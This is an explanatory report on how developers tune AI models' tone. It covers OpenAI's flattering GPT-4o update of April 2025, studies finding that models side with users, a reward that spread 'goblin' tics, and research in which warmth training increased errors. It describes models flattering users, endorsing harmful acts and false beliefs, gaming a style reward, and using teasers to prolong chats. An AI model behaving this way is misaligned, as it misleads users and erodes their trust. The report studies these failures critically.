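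That conclusion goes too far, because much of the apparent disagreement probably comes from the ranking method. Users submitted 59 different requests on average, so with 20 models to rank, a typical user saw each model about six times. With so few comparisons, the Bradley-Terry method can give a model an extreme score because it happened to win them all. Elo limits this effect by starting every model at the same rating and moving it by at most 32 points per vote. From the same votes, Bradley-Terry gave a correlation of 0.04 and Elo gave 0.43. Splitting each person's votes in half and ranking the models from each half would help test whether the remaining differences reflect personal taste. If a person's two rankings matched each other no better than they matched the overall one, the data would not show a distinct personal taste.

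Gârbacea and colleagues offer some better evidence that individual differences are real. They used the topics and writing style of people's requests to predict each person's rankings, and cut the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry compared with predicting the average ranking for everyone. But they chose the design of their prediction models by how well it did on the same 18 people they tested it on, so the improvement would probably be smaller for new users.

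Fitting a model to groups avoids some of these problems, because a group provides far more votes than one person does. The groups can be types of task as well as kinds of people. The same customer may want one sentence about a late card and two pages about a mortgage, and Arena's search leaderboard suggests that the style voters prefer does depend on the task. A bank could therefore learn one length preference for card queries and another for mortgages without knowing anything about the individual customer.

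The bank has another reason not to adapt its brand voice to each customer's taste, since it should sound like the same bank to everyone. It still has to decide whose votes count, because its brand team and its customers may disagree, as the experts and general readers did about the imitations of novelists. Pooling their votes would confuse whether a reply sounds like the bank with whether customers like it. The bank would do better to collect the two sets of votes separately and decide how much customer approval it would give up to keep its voice. A thumbs-up button in its app would record only the customers' votes.

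## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 and later changes of tone

In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, using clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as an extra reward. The new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published on 2 May after withdrawing the update. OpenAI was unusually frank for a large developer about how it tests a model's personality, though it called its diagnosis of the cause an early assessment.

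### How the rewards changed

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, it used supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with a weighted mix of reward signals. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe or consistent with the Model Spec, and others reflect whether users like it.

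The weights matter as much as the signals. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

$$R = (1-w)\,P + w\,U$$

where $P$ is the score from the primary signal, $U$ is the score for user approval and $w$ is the weight on approval. OpenAI has not published its weights or described its primary signal, so the numbers here are invented. A user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With $w = 0.2$, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. With $w = 0.5$, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, although the primary signal still favours honesty as strongly as before. OpenAI believes that something like this happened. Its primary signal had been holding sycophancy in check, and the changes in the April update weakened that signal's influence.

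Besides the clicks, OpenAI changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspects that the combination made the model flattering. For example, suppose the honest answer scores 0.16 higher than the flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.06. A test of any single change will still show the honest answer ahead by 0.10, but with all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.02.

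OpenAI says the new signal from user ratings is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since the user may have clicked it because the answer was right, was pleasant, or agreed with them.

### What the four checks could detect

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on a finished model before releasing it. One kind, offline evaluation, used prepared requests rather than live users and covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as models that mirror their users or encourage emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

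OpenAI could block a release over its safety evaluations, but it mostly used them to test for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, along with high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Someone who wants praise for a bad plan isn't malicious, and many bad plans have nothing to do with health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

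In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their usage with those of other users. The users with the new model seemed to like it. But the test was not independent of the training, because OpenAI had rewarded the model for thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups to see whether it was better. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. The test was also poorly suited to detecting a fault that takes time to annoy people. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

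The last check was what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk to a new model at length and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. They can notice a fault that nobody has thought to write a test for. This time, some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

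### The decision to launch

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test scores and positive user feedback against the unease of some expert testers. It launched the update because of the user feedback, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's decision to release the update despite testers' unease was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. The testers' complaint was vague, and OpenAI has not published how often such complaints had turned out to be right. If testers had disliked the feel of every previous update, their unease about this one would have meant little. A company might also reasonably hesitate to put a few employees' taste ahead of its customers' preferences.

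The evidence for releasing the update was weaker than it appeared, because the user trial had the same bias as the new reward and the offline tests didn't measure sycophancy. Unlike the users in the trial, the testers were also judging the model against a written standard that explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Their hunch was a good reason to look for a fault, even though it was weak evidence of how common the fault was. OpenAI could have asked them for the conversations that felt wrong, written a few hundred similar requests in which a user proposes something foolish, and counted how often the old and new versions approved.

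OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the personality had become "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI says it's fixing the 'annoying' new ChatGPT personality*, 2025). Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

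Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates, whereas the post-mortem discusses only one. If the flattery began with an earlier update, the A/B test would have understated it, because the test compared the new model with a version that was already somewhat flattering.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI didn't state how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, to stop a release. Someone will therefore still have to make much the same judgement when most of the numbers look good and some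 testers are uneasy.

A smaller incident in June 2025 shows how much easier deciding to withdraw an update is when a company already measures the fault. OpenAI had updated another model, o4-mini, to improve the length of its answers. OpenAI's automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags, and the company withdrew the update in less than a week.

### Eleven models and 2,405 people

Nearly a year after the GPT-4o update, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026) described the kind of test OpenAI had lacked. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four other developers on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had ruled that the writer was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature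 onto a document. A model judge marked whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

The main result is that models sided with users 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, since the chart of results shows each model's difference from the human rate. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. These rates exclude answers that took no clear side, and the median model took a side in only 885 of the 3,027 cases.

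On the Reddit posts, the models endorsed the writer in 51% of cases, though the forum's readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong. That is a poor result, but it doesn't by itself show a bias towards the user, because a model answering at random would endorse about 50%. The comparison with human advice is better evidence of such a bias. The models endorsed the harmful acts in 47% of cases.

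Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or disapproved. In the third, they described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows how much the agreeing replies changed people's ratings, in points on seven-point scales.

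| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the answers that made them less willing to apologise. They also trusted the model that agreed with them more, and some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view.

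The first experiment also tested manner separately from agreement by making half the replies warm and human-like and half neutral and machine-like. This difference had no significant effect on people's belief that they were right, their willingness to make amends or their ratings of quality. The researchers conclude that changing a model's style is unlikely to remove the harm, since a model with a neutral tone can still tell people they have done nothing wrong.

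Each participant in the study saw only one kind of reply, so "preferred" means that one group rated agreement more highly than another group rated disapproval. The study had no neutral reply, partly because people tended to take neutral answers as approval. Some of the preference may therefore be a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for praise. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The imagined disputes are clearer on this point because the forum had already judged them.

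### What approval can measure

The *Science* experiments show that a user's approval can rise as the advice gets worse. How far approval can be trusted depends on what the user can judge. If ChatGPT tells someone how to repair a tap and the tap still drips, a rating given afterwards will reflect the failure. Someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly has no such test, and has a personal interest in being told they didn't.

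Even a half-point advantage on a seven-point scale can matter in training, because it recurs over a very large number of answers and makes agreement slightly more likely each time. Cheng and colleagues suspect that optimising for immediate satisfaction has already pushed models towards agreement. They did not train a model to test this, so the GPT-4o update is more direct evidence, although it involved several changes at once.

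OpenAI first responded by promising to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with compliments that grow tiresome, but it will do less about bad advice that people never discover to be bad. A person who was persuaded not to apologise to a friend may feel just as pleased with the conversation a month later, and nobody asks the friend who deserved the apology. To catch such failures, a developer needs a judgement from somebody other than the user, such as the forum's readers or a tester who knows the standard.

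### From too cold to "cringe"

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, and users made the opposite complaint. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that objections filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. Some users were upset that the change had broken their working routines, so tone was not the only grievance. The next day Altman announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced.

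A week later OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, after users had found it too cold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. The new version would add phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start", which OpenAI distinguished from flattery. OpenAI also said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025). By then, therefore, the company was testing for the fault it had missed in April, although it gave no figures in the announcement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* noted that some people criticised the warmer version too.

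OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1 and added more preset styles. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes the model's everyday version as warmer. In January 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and 19 days later it made the same model more "measured and grounded".

In March, OpenAI made its model's tone more restrained. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), users had found the previous model preachy when it refused requests or discussed sensitive topics, and its tone could seem "cringe" because it made unwarranted assumptions about their feelings. OpenAI cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." It illustrated the change with two answers to a user who asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. The old model began by assuring the user that they were not broken, and OpenAI praised the new one for getting straight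 to the point.

But the new answer also opens with reassurance that the trouble isn't usually "something wrong with them". It later includes the claim that dating there is "harder for high-quality people", which implies that the user is one. OpenAI had removed a phrase that users disliked but kept much of the flattery. Another of its model answers, about baseball, ended with an offer to reveal "an interesting signal" about the sport's future. Thirteen days later, OpenAI released another update to reduce such "teaser-style phrasing", including endings that start with "If you want…".

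TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé “trop robotique”* (2026) described the teasers as a way to prolong the conversation. OpenAI hasn't explained where they came from. Rewarding a model for continued use would naturally produce them, since a user who responds to a teaser sends another message, but they could also have come from examples in the training data.

OpenAI's critics regard such features as deliberate. On 14 October 2026 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued the company, alleging that it concealed features that made ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic" to keep people using it for longer (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*). Seven other states sued the same day. No court had established the allegations when Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reported on them. OpenAI's post-mortem, by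 contrast, presents the 2025 update as an accident.

In November 2026 OpenAI began a trial that combined ChatGPT's Chat mode with Work, a mode for completing tasks. The trial started with a limited group of Pro subscribers, ahead of a wider release in December, according to Mint's *ChatGPT users may hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work* (2026). TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone* quotes one of these subscribers complaining that the personality they had crafted was gone. TechRadar's reporter asked both existing modes "How are you?" Work replied that it was doing well and it was good to hear from him. Chat added a smiley, joked about another Monday in the world of AI and asked how his morning was going.

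The contrast probably comes partly from the underlying models. In September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described the models in Work as separate from those in Chat, so combining the modes could change the voice even if nobody at OpenAI had decided to change it. Posts from a few early users don't show how many people object, and some of the anger was about shared usage limits. Still, someone who likes a brisk manner when preparing a spreadsheet may find it disappointing when they want to chat.

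### A moving target, divided users or poor measurement

This sequence could mean that people's wishes kept changing, and there is some evidence for that. OpenAI says that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was much less common a year before the GPT-4o update, and a tone that works for coding questions may not work for a conversation about bereavement. Phrases also lose their effect with repetition, so "Good question" may sound friendly the first time and mechanical the hundredth. OpenAI added such touches in August 2025, and Tom's Guide reported that by October 2026 it was cutting flattering language from GPT-6 Luna. People may also have judged GPT-5 cold only because they were used to GPT-4o.

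Disagreement among users explains more of the record. Even in April 2025, a Tom's Guide reviewer liked the cheerful ChatGPT that others found unbearable. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, some people welcomed the change and others complained. No shared default can satisfy both groups, and the company will hear mostly from the group it has annoyed. OpenAI wrote in its first statement on GPT-4o that a single default can't capture every preference of 500 million weekly users. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, made the same point about GPT-5.1 in VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5*.

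Preset styles work well for differences in taste, but they don't solve sycophancy. A person who picks "friendly" from a menu hasn't asked for worse advice. The experiments in *Science* suggest that developers can make a model friendly without making it sycophantic, because the harm came from taking the user's side and not from sounding warm.

Poor measurement explains the April failure best. OpenAI didn't want a sycophantic model, and its written standard discouraged one, so neither changing tastes nor divided users can explain the launch. The company had already acknowledged the difficulty in August 2024, when it told users that they tended to prefer a new version of GPT-4o but that it couldn't explain exactly how the answers differed, because measuring such changes in detail was still a research problem. When it released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it reported that hallucinations had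 fallen by 26.8% on high-stakes questions when the model used the web, and gave three similar figures for other conditions. For tone, it gave examples but no figures, and said that such problems "don't always show up in benchmarks".

OpenAI could separate the explanations by asking the same people to rate the same set of unlabelled answers every few months. If most people's ratings drifted in the same direction, tastes would be changing. If each person's ratings stayed the same but differed from other people's, users would be divided. If one person rated the same answer differently from week to week, or liked single answers from a model but disliked long conversations with it, the ratings would be a poor guide to what they wanted. Between August 2025 and February 2026, when paying users could choose between GPT-4o and its successors, OpenAI could have used a blind comparison to find out how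 many of the people who asked for GPT-4o back could recognise its voice.

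## The reward for a "nerdy" personality that spread goblins

In the spring of 2026, some ChatGPT users found that the model kept mentioning goblins. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes one phrase they reported, "because ovens are filthy little goblins". On 29 April, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The habit was far less serious than the flattery of the GPT-4o update, but it appeared in answers to people who had never chosen that personality.

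### A prompt with no creatures in it

In the system prompt for its Nerdy personality, OpenAI told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", to promote science and philosophy, and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also described the world as strange and told the model that this strangeness should be "acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed". In the passages it published, OpenAI did not ask for goblins or any other creature.

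OpenAI also trained the model with a reward for answers that suited the personality. OpenAI did not know that this reward gave especially high scores to metaphors with creatures in them. Even a small bonus affects training, because training favours answers that score above the average. If the model writes four equally good answers, and the one with a goblin scores 0.66 while the others score 0.60, training makes the goblin answer more likely.

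### Tracing the habit to the reward

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked that the check include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

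Mentions of "goblin" rose again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI broke them down by personality. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly. But a third of the mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality.

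The company then compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher. If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been near 50%. OpenAI did not report how much higher the scores were or how many datasets it audited, so 76.2% could mean 16 out of 21 datasets or 762 out of 1,000.

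This explained the goblins in Nerdy answers but not the ones elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions went from 20 to 60 per thousand answers with the prompt and from 0.2 to 0.6 without it, both rates would have tripled, although the second would still be tiny.

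OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers. This is the most likely explanation, though another cause affecting both kinds of answer could also produce a parallel rise. Training two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would have tested this directly, but OpenAI describes no such experiment.

### How a rewarded habit enters later training data

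OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But both kinds of answer come from the same model, and a change to its settings can affect both. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that can strengthen a habit from one round of training to the next:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
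4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns to reproduce the examples, including the word.

The fourth step matters most for the spread. An answer about ovens that mentions a goblin may enter the collection because its advice is sound. The habit can then continue without the original reward. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

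This explains why retiring the personality in mid-March did not end the problem. Mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking because nobody was using the Nerdy prompt any more. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, still mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how such a habit spreads, using two small models that outsiders can retrain. The team generated answers to everyday requests, with a goblin mentioned in every answer, then trained models to reproduce them, each under a single system prompt. One of these prompts was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The habit spread widely when the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant" instead. A Llama model trained under that prompt mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers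 under the same prompt and 50.5% under others.

Training under a distinctive persona had a much narrower effect, unless the model had already learned the habit in its ordinary voice, without an added system prompt. The table shows how often goblins appeared, averaged over three personas.

| Goblin training | Answers under the persona | Answers under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
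| Ordinary voice only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Ordinary voice, then persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Persona training raised the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts by about 22 percentage points in a model that already had the habit, but to only 0.4% in a model that didn't. OpenAI could have given its later models the habit before persona training by reusing goblin answers as general examples. The 0.4% result is also compatible with the parallel rise OpenAI saw, because it may be a large relative increase for a model that almost never mentioned goblins before. But Zhao and colleagues taught the habit through examples that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's model learned it from a reward, and a habit learned that way may spread differently.

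### Removing the goblins

Besides retiring the personality, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These steps should help later models, but they came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's employees noticed its tendency to mention goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI therefore instructed Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Wired reported the instruction the day before OpenAI published its account, according to Mother Jones.

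An instruction is quick to add, but it leaves the habit in the model. OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction and get the goblins back. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) warn in *Antislop* that telling a model to avoid certain words has limited effect and may backfire. They built a program that checks the text for banned phrases as the model writes. When it finds one, it goes back to where the phrase began, makes the phrase's first word or word fragment less likely and lets the model try again. The program suppressed 8,000 patterns without lowering the quality of the writing, but it slowed generation by 69% to 96%. They also used the corrections to train the model, which removed 83% to 92% of the unwanted patterns and kept quality within 1% of the original.

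Filtering by word also has drawbacks. Removing every answer that mentioned frogs would have thrown away mostly good ones, as OpenAI's search showed. A word filter would also miss creatures that appear without being named. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in keyboard characters and got something more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

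A developer who wants to keep a playful personality could try to stop its habits from spreading. Zhao and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term trains the model to use the new style under the chosen prompt. In the second, $f_0$ is the model before training, $f_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $s_0$ is the default setting with no added system prompt. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models' answers to a request $x$ are, so this term penalizes changes to the model's ordinary voice. In the Llama model trained as a helpful assistant, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%. Mixing in examples of the original model's ordinary answers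 cut them to 5.4%. Neither method removes the tic from the setting where the developer trained it, so Nerdy users would still have seen goblin mentions.

### Why OpenAI found the fault late

Most faults in a new model show up as a falling test score or a sudden jump in some training measurement, but the goblins caused neither. OpenAI wrote that a single "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming", and a person grading that answer would have had no reason to mark it down. The Nerdy reward even gave such answers higher scores.

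The problem was repetition, which nobody could measure until someone had identified the word to count. In November, that depended on one researcher having noticed a few examples. The count covered all of ChatGPT, so the average hid how concentrated the habit was. OpenAI's later figures put the rate in Nerdy answers at about 27 times the overall average. A percentage rise also doesn't show how common a word is, and OpenAI has published no absolute rates. Gizmodo reported that by March some users were complaining that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation".

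A bank could easily miss a similar fault. Suppose it trains a model to sound friendly in replies about cards, and the reward accidentally favours the word "pop", as in "pop into a branch". No single reply about cards would look wrong, so the bank might discover the habit only after it had spread to conversations where it is inappropriate, such as asking a widow to "pop in" with the death certificate.

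### Finding tics without naming them first

Researchers have developed ways to search for overused language without a list of suspects. Paech and colleagues had a model write 2,000 pieces of fiction and computed a ratio for every word and short phrase $p$:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

Here $f$ is the phrase's frequency in each collection of text. In stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human writing. The ratio is so large partly because people rarely use the name.

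*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) instead compared two versions of a Llama model, one before and one after training on human preferences. Both versions continued the same 9,853 medical abstracts. After the training, "nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and 814 words became significantly more common. One was "radar", apparently because several abstracts were about radar.

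OpenAI could have run a comparison like this between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and it might have flagged "goblin" without a researcher's tip. But a rise of 175% would have been far down a list topped by rises of several thousand per cent, so somebody would still have had to recognize it as a problem.

Lists of known tics also go out of date. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found that "delve", once the best-known sign of AI writing, peaked in 2024 in papers for a leading conference on human-computer interaction and had declined by 2026. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that marker words in AI-assisted astronomy papers fell from 3.5 times the background rate in 2023 to 1.5 times in 2026, even as more authors used AI. A developer who counts only known tics, such as "delve" or goblins, may miss the next one and think the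 problem has been solved.

Giving a model the same task several times can reveal habits that no word list covers. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gave 18 models 112 writing tasks, up to ten times each, and measured how often a model's attempts at the same task began with the same five words. On a scale where 100 means every attempt began identically, Mistral Large scored 91.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 24.8. Some repetition is appropriate, such as greeting the recipient of an email by name, but ignoring greetings and headings lowered Mistral Large's score only to 90.0.

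Frequency alone can't show that a phrase is a fault. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the situation calls for. It proposes reporting both the share of answers that contain a pattern and the share in which the pattern is unwarranted. If 30 answers in a thousand mention frogs and 28 of those are about biology, the pattern appears in 3% of answers and is unwarranted in 0.2%. If the same number mention goblins but only five of those are about fantasy games, it is unwarranted in 2.5%. The paper also recommends finding patterns in one sample and testing them on another, so that a word that was common by chance in the first sample isn't mistaken for a habit.

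The second figure requires human judgement. People can count goblins reliably, but they may not agree on whether a particular goblin is charming. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Roongta and colleagues, 2025), annotators labelled texts as "slop" or not, and Cohen's kappa between pairs of them ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, which is lower than for the bank's two employees.

### Why creatures?

OpenAI has not explained why the Nerdy reward favoured goblins. Mother Jones attributes the scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account doesn't specify whether they came from people, a reward model or a model judge. A judge asked to look for playful language might well have treated a mention of a goblin as easy evidence of it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) warns that any feature that tends to accompany the wanted behaviour can lead to this kind of reward hacking.

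If the scores came from human choices, even a slight preference might have been enough. Juzek and Ward showed people pairs of abstracts in which one version contained more of the words that preference training seemed to encourage. People chose that version 52.4% of the time. The evidence for this preference is weaker than the paper suggests. The preference was statistically significant in a simple test, but a second analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and between abstracts, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts the result only 1.5 standard errors from an even split.

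New tools can help developers find such preferences in a reward model before they use it for training. From 50 pairs of scored answers, *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six features that a reward model seemed to favour, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. *UNMASK* (2026) found known biases about length and formatting in a collection of human preferences without anyone specifying them in advance.

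OpenAI could also have rescored the same answers after replacing "little goblin" with "little nuisance". A drop in the scores would have shown that the reward favoured the creature itself. If the scores had stayed the same, goblins were probably just common in answers that were playful in other ways, and filtering out creature words would not have stopped the reward from encouraging some other tic.

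## Training models to sound warm

The Nerdy reward spread a harmless word into unrelated conversations. Training a model's conversational style might also affect the accuracy of its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They retrained five language models to sound warmer, then asked them questions with known answers.

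The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a question about whether Adolf Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The version trained to sound warm called the question an "intriguing piece of history" and said that declassified US documents supported the claim that he escaped.

### Turning warmth into examples

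Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. Like the definition of conversational human voice, this depends on the reader, so the researchers also chose features of the text to train on: expressions of empathy, words such as "we", an informal register and language that validates the user's feelings.

They then had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations as if each came from the user's closest and most supportive friend, with instructions to leave the facts and content unchanged. The researchers compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the five models to write like the warm versions.

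To check that the models had become warmer, they used a measure called SocioT Warmth, which compares how well a text fits after two kinds of opening:

$$W(t) = \log P(t \mid \text{My friend said}) - \log P(t \mid \text{The stranger said})$$

GPT-2, an older language model, supplies the probabilities. If a reply $t$ is twice as likely after the warm opening, $W$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The full measure also uses openings such as "My mentor said" and "The examiner said". The models' scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after the second pass. Human raters also found the retrained models' replies warmer than the originals'.

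These checks are strong evidence that the models sounded warmer, but they are less able to distinguish warmth from agreement. A friend is more likely than an examiner to tell someone they are right, so agreeable text may get a high warmth score even if it isn't especially kind.

### More errors, especially with sad users

The five models were Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. The researchers gave them 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), and 125 from Disinfo (conspiracy theories). They asked each question both on its own and with an added sentence about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model or what was at stake. They then repeated every version with a false belief attached, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

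In the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, GPT-4o graded the models' answers, and two of the researchers graded 235 of them by hand. The two researchers agreed with each other on 95.7% of those answers (a kappa of 0.92), and GPT-4o agreed with one on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%. Judges of style rarely agree this well, but these researchers measured something checkable, even though they had changed the models' style.

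Training models to sound warm raised their share of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points on average. The rise was 8.6 points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The gap between the warm and original models' error rates grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model.

When users stated a false belief, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. But not all of these errors came from sycophancy, because the warm models also made more mistakes when nobody stated a belief. Subtracting one gap from the other isolates the extra effect of the belief. With $E$ as the error rate, the preprint's figures give

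$$(E_{\text{warm, belief}} - E_{\text{original, belief}}) - (E_{\text{warm}} - E_{\text{original}}) = 10.98 - 7.60 = 3.38$$

A false belief therefore raised the error rate of warm models by about 3.4 points more than that of the original models. The other 7.6 points came from mistakes that the warm models tended to make even without the false belief.

### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The paper's abstract reports a much bigger effect, with error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and the University of Oxford repeated that range in its announcement. No average in the paper is near the top of that range, but some results for individual models are. The table gives the preprint's figures for each model's rise in errors, in percentage points, averaged over the question sets.

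| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.25 | 12.96 | 5.24 | 15.06 |
| Llama-70B | 4.76 | 11.45 | 4.48 | 10.18 |
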